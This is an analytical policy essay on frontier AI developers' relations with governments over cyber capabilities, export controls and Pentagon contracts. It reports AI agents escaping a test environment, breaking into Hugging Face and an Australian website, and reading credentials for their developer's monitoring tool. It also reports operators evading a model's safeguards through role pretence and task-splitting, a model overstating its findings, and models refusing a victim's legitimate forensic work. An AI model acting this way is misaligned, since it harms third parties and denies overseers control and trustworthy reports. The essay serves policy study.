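Reporting flaws can also hurt the government. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw that the NSA is already using against a foreign military. If Anthropic tells the software's maker, the agency loses that access. The NSA could ask Anthropic to wait, but that would reveal a secret to a company. Lohn noted that hacking tools rarely stay useful for long and that AI could shorten that time further by speeding up discovery and patching. A private programme that fixes thousands of flaws will presumably make some government tools useless by accident, and the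 equities process gives the agencies that own them no say.

China has dealt with this by making companies report to the state. Since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours. Many foreign analysts suspect that China's intelligence services see these reports early.

### The code-breaking discoveries of late 2026

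Intelligence agencies were once further ahead in cryptography than in any other field. In 1974, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful method of attacking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew the method and wanted it kept secret. IBM agreed, and the company's silence protected an American advantage until two Israeli academics discovered the method independently and published it around 1990. An IBM researcher told the story in 1994.

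In late 2026 the NSA reportedly made a similar request, and this time the secret looks much harder to keep. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a fast attack, requiring a quantum computer, on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards based on lattices. It expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers.

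Officials are more worried about the unpublished discoveries. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these concern cryptography now in use and led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer codes, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), summarising a New York Times account, reports that the NSA responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

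The companies themselves had told the government about the weaknesses. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Lohn had anticipated the technical side of this. Experts believe that most of the encryption in use is hard to break, but nobody has proved that it is secure, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might break it. Who would own that AI matters just as much. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses, so two companies have either matched or overtaken it in one of its most closely guarded skills.

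A pause might not achieve much anyway. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long a pause could help. If other developers are between three months and a year behind, two companies staying silent would keep a weakness secret for about that long. That is enough time to replace some important systems, but far too little to replace them all.

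### When a state uses a company's model

Foreign states can also use a developer's model to attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using Claude to break into organisations. It investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims it could identify. On November 13 it published its findings and attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

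The operators got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm and by breaking the job into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators still had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders test its account or look for the same intruders.

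It is a little odd that a Chinese state group would use an American product for this, since China has many skilled hackers. Claude may have been better than anything the group had, or it may only have been cheaper than people. But using Claude meant that Anthropic could see every request. Lohn pointed out that when attackers depend on a company's servers, the company has a chance to monitor them, stop them and keep records. The attacker's instructions were on Anthropic's computers, so tracing the attack did not require spies, as it apparently had in the Sony case.

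Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but some will not bother. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a month-long operation, beginning in December 2025, in which attackers used Claude to steal large amounts of data from several Mexican government agencies. In August 2026 Taiwan reported an AI-assisted attack that it suspected China-linked groups had carried out. The Israeli company Dream said the AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had surveyed government systems, extracted data and then moved on to the government's technology suppliers.

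American agencies are customers too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to make their models available on classified systems, including top-secret ones. Just Security also cites reporting from June that Anthropic was supporting the NSA in using Mythos for offensive operations. If that is right, Lohn's suggestion was half correct. The agency may well keep its lead in carrying out attacks, because it can add its own targets, secret access and legal authority to the model's abilities. But that lead would depend on a product owned by a company that can sell much the same ability to others.

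### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced so that the test would show their full ability. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to break in. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

The attack ran from July 9 to July 13. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it consisted of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and got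 into four accounts on other services. But Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, and one of its engineers noticed that the agent had only simulated its destructive commands to the company's cloud systems.

At first, nobody outside OpenAI knew where the attack had come from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but the company couldn't identify the model. It reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 21, twelve days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity. According to a Reuters account that Forlini cites, OpenAI's staff only began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of July 18–19.

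OpenAI had chances to notice sooner. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had seen agents access the internet without permission. Sabin reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. On July 19, as staff were starting to work out what had happened, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A developer may therefore have to protect its model weights from its own models as well as from spies.

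When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first gave the records to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An American company attacked by an American developer's models had to rely on a Chinese model for its forensic work.

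Other developers have had accidents like OpenAI's. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that Anthropic's models hacked three outside organisations during testing, Google's hacked three companies and Meta's hacked one. The security firm Irregular ran the tests for Google and Meta. It traced Meta's case to a problem Anthropic had already disclosed, so developers that share a testing contractor can have the same accident.

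Current law does not clearly cover this situation. The main federal hacking statute generally covers people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and it's hard to say who at OpenAI intended to do so. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve its documents. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not plan to sue for the time being but wanted American law amended.

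### What if the victim had been a foreign ministry?

Suppose the models had inferred that the answers were on a foreign ministry's servers. The ministry's staff would have found an intruder with the skills of a leading intelligence service, working partly through American companies' systems. They would have suspected the United States, and Washington would have denied it, as a guilty government would also have done. If Reuters is right about when OpenAI's staff saw the first signs, nobody in Washington could have known who was responsible for about nine days.

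Something close to this happened to an ally when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health department website that publishes statistics on medical spending. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing a department's generic address. The Associated Press first dated the break-in to July 18 and later to June 18, so the delay was about eight or twelve weeks. The agent had seen no personal information. But Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion, and officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them twelve days after the email.

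Australia held the company responsible for this. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government has since planned an AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

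International law supports that approach. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, but not normally for what private people or companies do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions. A state is responsible for private bodies to which it has given governmental powers, for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, records that Australia applies much the same tests to cyber operations. *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives an easier example, in which a state organ, one country's defence department, disables another country's tax office.

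The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it lacked effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A Pentagon contract with OpenAI falls well short of that control. A state can also become responsible by adopting the conduct as its own, which would be easier to do by mistake. The same court held in 1980 that Iran became responsible for the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran once its leaders endorsed it. An American president who defended an American company's intrusion out of loyalty could make the United States responsible for it when it otherwise would not be.

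A government might also be at fault for failing to prevent the attack. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. Nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines, but the court found that it must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty, called due diligence, binds states in cyberspace. *Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) describes it as a promising way to hold states accountable, and finds a patchwork of protective duties in existing law. Kenny (2023) replies that states at the United Nations have consistently treated it as a voluntary norm, and that too few of them act as if it were binding.

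If the duty does bind, much depends on the word "knowingly". In early July 2026 the American government could fairly have said that it didn't expect a test to end this way. By October four developers had admitted to similar accidents, so that excuse would be much weaker next time.

| What happened | Is the United States responsible? |
|---|---|
| A developer's test goes wrong without the government's knowledge | Almost certainly not |
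| The government knew that such tests were dangerous and took no precautions | Disputed |
| The president endorses the intrusion and lets it continue | Probably |
| A company hits the ministry by mistake during an operation that the government directs | Probably |

The answer affects what the victim state may do. It can demand compensation from a responsible state and take countermeasures, meaning steps that would otherwise break international law. Against a company, it has police, courts and extradition requests, which aren't much use without American cooperation. The two governments could also settle the matter between themselves. In the 1930s an arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay for damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter had done to farms in Washington State. The process took years, and it worked because both countries had agreed to the tribunal.

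A rival government would probably not wait that long or trust an American court, and it may not see a developer as separate from the state. Lohn warned that AI could increase the risk of accidental escalation through more frequent attacks with less human oversight, but was referring to deliberate attacks. An accident during a test is worse in one respect, because the developer's own government, which could explain what happened, may learn about it after the victim does.

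### Private hackers under government direction

The cyber precedent forbids companies to strike back, but in August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that deliberately brings them into offensive operations. Under the new programme, vetted American firms can gather information about foreign criminal groups, propose cyber operations against them and help to conduct such operations. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security run the programme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* says that Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

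The memorandum puts firms under the government's control, so it is not a general licence to hack back. They may target only foreign groups that commit cybercrime against the United States, its people or its interests. They may not carry out an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Just Security notes that keeping a cyber operation below those thresholds is by no means easy.

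The rule about foreign governments could cause the most trouble. A group is off limits if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under one's direction. The programme treats a group as a legitimate target unless the intelligence agencies provide clear evidence of such a connection. But some state hackers work for gangs in their spare time, and some gangs do occasional jobs for the government that protects them. If an American firm attacked a gang that Russia uses twice a year, Moscow might see that as an attack on a Russian asset.

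Supervision weakens the United States' legal position if something goes wrong. The White House says that operations take place "under the direction, control, and authority of the U.S. Government", which is close to the wording of the rule that makes a state responsible for private conduct. If a supervised firm attacked a foreign ministry by mistake, the United States would struggle to argue that the attack was a private matter. A state is also responsible when a body to which it has given governmental powers exceeds its instructions, so showing that the firm had disobeyed might not help.

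The memorandum does not exclude operations by AI agents. Just Security expects the administration to be open to them, and warns about an agent going astray in a real attack on an enemy. Its proposals include realistic testing on simulated networks, a way to shut an agent down, records that nobody can alter, and a narrower list of targets when AI carries out the operation. It also calls for stronger penalties for negligent firms and prompt reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. These proposals seem modest given that in July a leading developer took days to notice that its own agents were inside another company's systems.

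### Does any of this change cyber conflict?

Scholars of cyber conflict have good reasons to be sceptical of claims that a new tool changes everything. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (*International Security*, 2021) argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, because they have to make someone else's system do something its owner doesn't want, without the owner noticing. Gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others. A fast operation leaves less time to study the target, so its effects are weaker or harder to predict. A very destructive one is more likely to get out of hand. The argument draws on Russian operations against Ukraine, which mostly achieved less than people had feared. NotPetya did far more, but it got out of control and even hit Russian companies.

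One part of the article, which appeared five years before the events of 2026, now looks weaker. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to take experts weeks or months, and models have made both much faster. In Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face hack may affect the geopolitics of AI*, Vinh Nguyen discusses two assumptions of cybersecurity that AI has shaken: that sophisticated attacks would stay expensive, and that people would remain involved in the decisions that matter. Hugging Face's attackers got into several of its internal systems within a weekend, with no person guiding them.

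The trade-off with control has held up better. OpenAI's models were fast and persistent, but OpenAI had no control over them and for days didn't know what they were doing. In the Claude campaign, the Chinese group kept people in charge of the important decisions and still had to deal with results Claude had invented. AI may help less than the tests suggest when a state wants to damage a particular system on a particular day without hitting anything else.

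Private companies can now do some of the work that Stuxnet required. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows, which was extraordinary in 2010 and strong evidence that a state was behind it. Several companies can now find such flaws in large numbers. But the attackers also reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges like Iran's and needed a person to carry the malware into a plant with no internet connection. No developer is known to be able to do these things.

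## Does the government protect AI companies or control them?

Under the cyber precedent, the government protects companies and mostly asks for their cooperation in return, though it has sometimes required it. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline owners to report attacks within 12 hours. But Colonial had closed the pipeline itself, and officials wanted it open again as soon as possible. In June 2026, by contrast, a letter from the Commerce Department led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two best models from every customer, although nobody had attacked the company.

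### Eighteen days in June

The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The government was worried about their hacking ability. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

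In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to stop giving foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. But the order also applied to an office worker in Toronto and to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

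Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, as Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. So the company switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, late that night. In the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, the software company Netscape could offer foreigners a browser with weaker encryption, but Anthropic would have had to check passports to treat foreign users differently.

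Anthropic called the order a probable "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company and the government therefore disagreed more about how the state should use this power than about whether it should have it.

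In a June 26 letter, Lutnick loosened the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable. Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on future releases, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios noted after the letter that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreaking concerns. A letter on June 30 removed the controls on both models, Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and the public could use Fable 5 again by July 1.

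### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company hands controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also write privately to a single company to say it now needs a licence. Both powers existed before 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the new step was to treat access to a model as an export of the model.

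Someone who uses Fable types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. A deemed export requires the company to "release" the technology, and the department had explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. By that reasoning, answering a foreigner's question is not an export.

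The department's best reply is probably that access lets a foreign developer copy some of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Since slow and incomplete copying did not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to Fable one.

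The letter had other weak points. It cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted nearly all foreigners. The Biden administration's classification for model weights might have been a more natural basis for the order, but the Trump administration had cancelled it in May 2025. Rozenshtein still considered the legal authority plausible, and has suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled item.

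A legal technology company sued on June 23. The department dropped the controls a week later, so the legal question may stay open until it imposes similar controls again.

### A voluntary framework that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order meant to make such emergencies less likely. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how it works. National security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A developer may then ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to fall under the framework, and if so, it can give the government access up to 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

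The government was soon influencing who could use new models anyway. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI still complied, because it thought this was the best way to reach wider release.

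In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. No law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, but a developer that releases one without the government's approval now knows that a letter could stop the release the same evening.

The pressure on developers to grant early access probably comes less from the sales they would lose in a shutdown than from not knowing how long it would last and having to explain themselves to customers who built their businesses on the model. Suppose early access delays a release by the full 30 days, and a developer that refuses it has a one-in-four chance of a shutdown. The shutdown would have to last more than 120 days for the developer to lose more days of sales, on average, than it would from the delay. With an 18-day shutdown, it would lose fewer even if the shutdown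 were certain. But the real delay may be much shorter than 30 days, because the government can test a model while the developer is still doing its own tests.

Developers and their customers also can't read the rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The news site The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing. Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers, or whether a developer that joins may still share its model with other governments. The process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws is also secretive, but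 its rules are public.

### What the White House Accord adds

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). They promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

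The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

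The White House seems to have July's accidents in mind when it describes the controls. They should ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. External audits would be useful, since outsiders have no good way to check a developer's account of its own testing. But the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If each company writes its own internal standards, two clean audits may also mean quite different things. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies, although both run other developers' models in their data centres.

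Only Congress could give the government a clear and lasting power to block a model, and it has not done so. As of December 4, members had put forward three main proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
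- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for some harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

Developers might gain from a law like this, because a statute can set a deadline for the government's decision, require officials to give reasons and let the company appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections on the evening of June 12.

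### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government also buys what these companies make, which gives the companies some influence over the government. An AI developer can write limits into its contract and train the model to refuse certain requests, whereas an electric utility cannot tell the army what it may do with electricity.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through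 the court's opinion.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" to the Pentagon. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Congress had passed the law behind Hegseth's declaration in 2018, when it was worried that Chinese and Russian suppliers might tamper with their products. Hegseth used it against an American company after a dispute over contract terms.

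Both sides had a serious argument. An army cannot easily plan around a tool that may refuse an order, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers often decide what the law allows, and Congress has said little about what AI may do with data on millions of people. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose whom to kill also has an ordinary commercial reason not to sell it for that purpose.

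The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

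The appeals ruling supports a ban on contractors using Claude for their Pentagon work, but the effects may go further. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### How much leverage does a developer have?

A developer's bargaining power depends mostly on how much better its model is than the next best one available. When several developers have near-equal models, the Pentagon loses little by dropping one. By May it had agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on classified systems. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon could not have avoided them by switching to another leading developer. But these developers compete for contracts, and an agreement among them to refuse the same work might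 break antitrust law.

A developer with a clear lead is harder to replace. In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to get rid of Anthropic's products, but by June the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in offensive operations. If that report is right, one part of the department wanted the model enough to keep using it while the rest was removing the company's products.

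Developers also have leverage through their staff, because the government can seize chips but cannot make researchers do good work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. But this leverage can fade. After the protest Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, and it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

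### Who should be in charge?

Some people think private ownership of the most capable models can't last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. This might not mean literal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner suggested that the developers could end up working with the Pentagon as aircraft manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin do.

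A single state project would have security advantages. It would give thieves one target instead of several. The government could require the strictest security without persuading shareholders to pay for it, and it could make promises to rival states about models it owned.

But one project is easier to sabotage than several, and it might lose many of the people who make it work. The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks. A project that admitted only staff with security clearances would exclude most foreign researchers permanently. A single project is also politically dangerous because, if AI did provide a decisive capability, the president would control it and few people would be in a position to refuse an order. Anthropic could quarrel with the Pentagon only because the government did not own the company.

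The law makes sudden nationalisation difficult, though not impossible. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, and their owners got them back in 1920. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government also has milder powers, including a Korean War law that lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders.

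Others would leave the companies independent and improve the rules between them and the state. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard way to assess a model's security risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds one. An aviation regulator can set a deadline for repairs or limit how airlines use an aircraft before grounding the whole fleet. A similar approach might have worked in June. The government could perhaps have given Anthropic a week to fix the jailbreak, or asked it to block hacking requests, and left everyone else's access alone.

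Critics of both approaches worry that whoever checks a model for security will end up deciding which companies succeed. Loesel (2026) preferred voluntary testing, warning in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* a month before the June order that a government choke point would become a political tool. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had in practice created a mandatory approval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider habit of governing by presidential discretion and bypassing the usual rules.

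The suspicion has some basis. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* guesses that officials were not very worried about Fable and were mainly continuing their feud with Anthropic. That seems too strong, since the government also restricted OpenAI's new models that month and lifted its restriction on Fable in less than three weeks. But nobody outside the government can rule it out while the rules are secret and the same administration is fighting Anthropic in court. Publishing the criteria would help officials who are acting honestly as much as companies that suspect them.

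### Whose side is a global company on?

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the technology industry should become a "trusted and neutral digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and helps no government attack them. The following year, 34 companies pledged not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and businesses. *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), by the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, separates this idea into two claims. The first is that the companies are on a par with governments, and the second is that they are in some sense neutral.

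The first claim looks weak for AI developers. Switzerland does not have to shut its banks when an American cabinet secretary sends a letter ordering it to. Anthropic, by contrast, complied with the export order within hours, although it resisted the Pentagon and won in one court.

Leading American developers are not really neutral either. Anthropic keeps Claude out of China and has argued for tighter controls on chip exports, and several developers supply the Pentagon. Smith's promise was possible partly because Microsoft could help defend a customer without helping to attack anyone. A model that finds software flaws can be used for both defense and attack, and the developer may not know which one a secret customer is using it for.

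Eichensehr also described a triangle of companies, governments and users, in which a company sometimes sides with its users against a government and sometimes with a government against its users. Which side it takes can depend on the users' nationality. Anthropic risked its Pentagon business to prevent mass surveillance of Americans, but the prohibition in its contract did not cover people in Germany or India, who also use Claude. The US government would hardly have accepted a ban on spying abroad. Anthropic therefore helps protect foreign customers against many threats, but probably not against American intelligence.

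### Allies who can lose access overnight

In February 2026 the White House offered allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*. The June order was meant to keep a dangerous tool from hostile spies, but it also took the tool from some of the people defending networks against them. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) complained that the order cut off a researcher in London and a whole company in Berlin on the same terms as anyone in an enemy state. Axios reported that it also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

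Cloud companies commonly promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. An 18-day shutdown lowers the figure to about 95% even if nothing else goes wrong, and no hospital or tax office would knowingly accept that from an essential supplier.

An ally that buys from two American developers is still vulnerable, because the US government can restrict both. The ally could keep an open-weight model ready on its own computers, where nobody can withdraw it. Such a model would be some months behind the best closed ones, but it would be an acceptable backup for most office work. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country worried about depending on Washington may end up relying on Chinese companies for new versions.

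Allies also have some leverage. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American developers depend on factories in Taiwan. But a government that held back those machines would hurt its own companies, and it would slow American AI over months or years, while the Commerce Department needed one evening to act.

### How China differs

Chinese developers are mostly private companies too, but the state can direct them in more ways, and it is harder for them to refuse. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the Chinese public, partly so that officials can control the models' political output. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state bodies hold small stakes with special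 rights in some of their subsidiaries. A Chinese developer that refused to let the army use its model for surveillance would take a much bigger risk than Anthropic did.

The companies still have their own interests and aren't simply instruments of the state. They compete fiercely with one another and want things the government doesn't want them to have. In 2025 officials pressed them not to buy certain Nvidia chips because Beijing wanted to build up Chinese chip makers, though many of the companies would have preferred the better hardware. Because the companies habitually publish their weights, Beijing also lacks the kind of control Washington used in June. It can stop the next release, but it can't recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded.

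The most important difference between China and the United States is what a company can do after the state acts against it. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months, and the company reorganised as the regulators wanted. Anthropic, by contrast, openly criticised the Pentagon, took it to court twice and won once. Four days after Anthropic lost the appeal, the White House invited it and five other companies to sign the accord.

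## Which lessons from cyber defence still hold?

Some of the lessons companies and governments have learned from decades of cyberattacks may still be useful to AI developers, even where the cyber precedent as a whole fits them badly. Six lessons come up most often, and each should be judged separately because they depend on different facts about the attacker and the target.

### Denial does more than punishment

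Russia's war against Ukraine is good evidence that defence can do more than the threat of punishment. By the end of February 2022 Russia was already at war and facing heavy sanctions, so a threat to punish its hackers added little. Ukraine's defensive measures helped more. A week before the invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that ministries could keep data on foreign cloud servers. In April its defenders, working with the security firm ESET, stopped malware that would have cut off electricity in one region. Some attacks still succeeded, including one that disabled thousands of satellite modems on the morning of the invasion.

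Denying attackers access can also take little effort. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The attack reportedly worked on devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

This lesson holds for developers. It applies even more strongly to theft, because a government can't punish a theft that nobody notices. The exception is open attack with missiles or bombs, where the threat of retaliation probably protects a data centre better than physical defences do.

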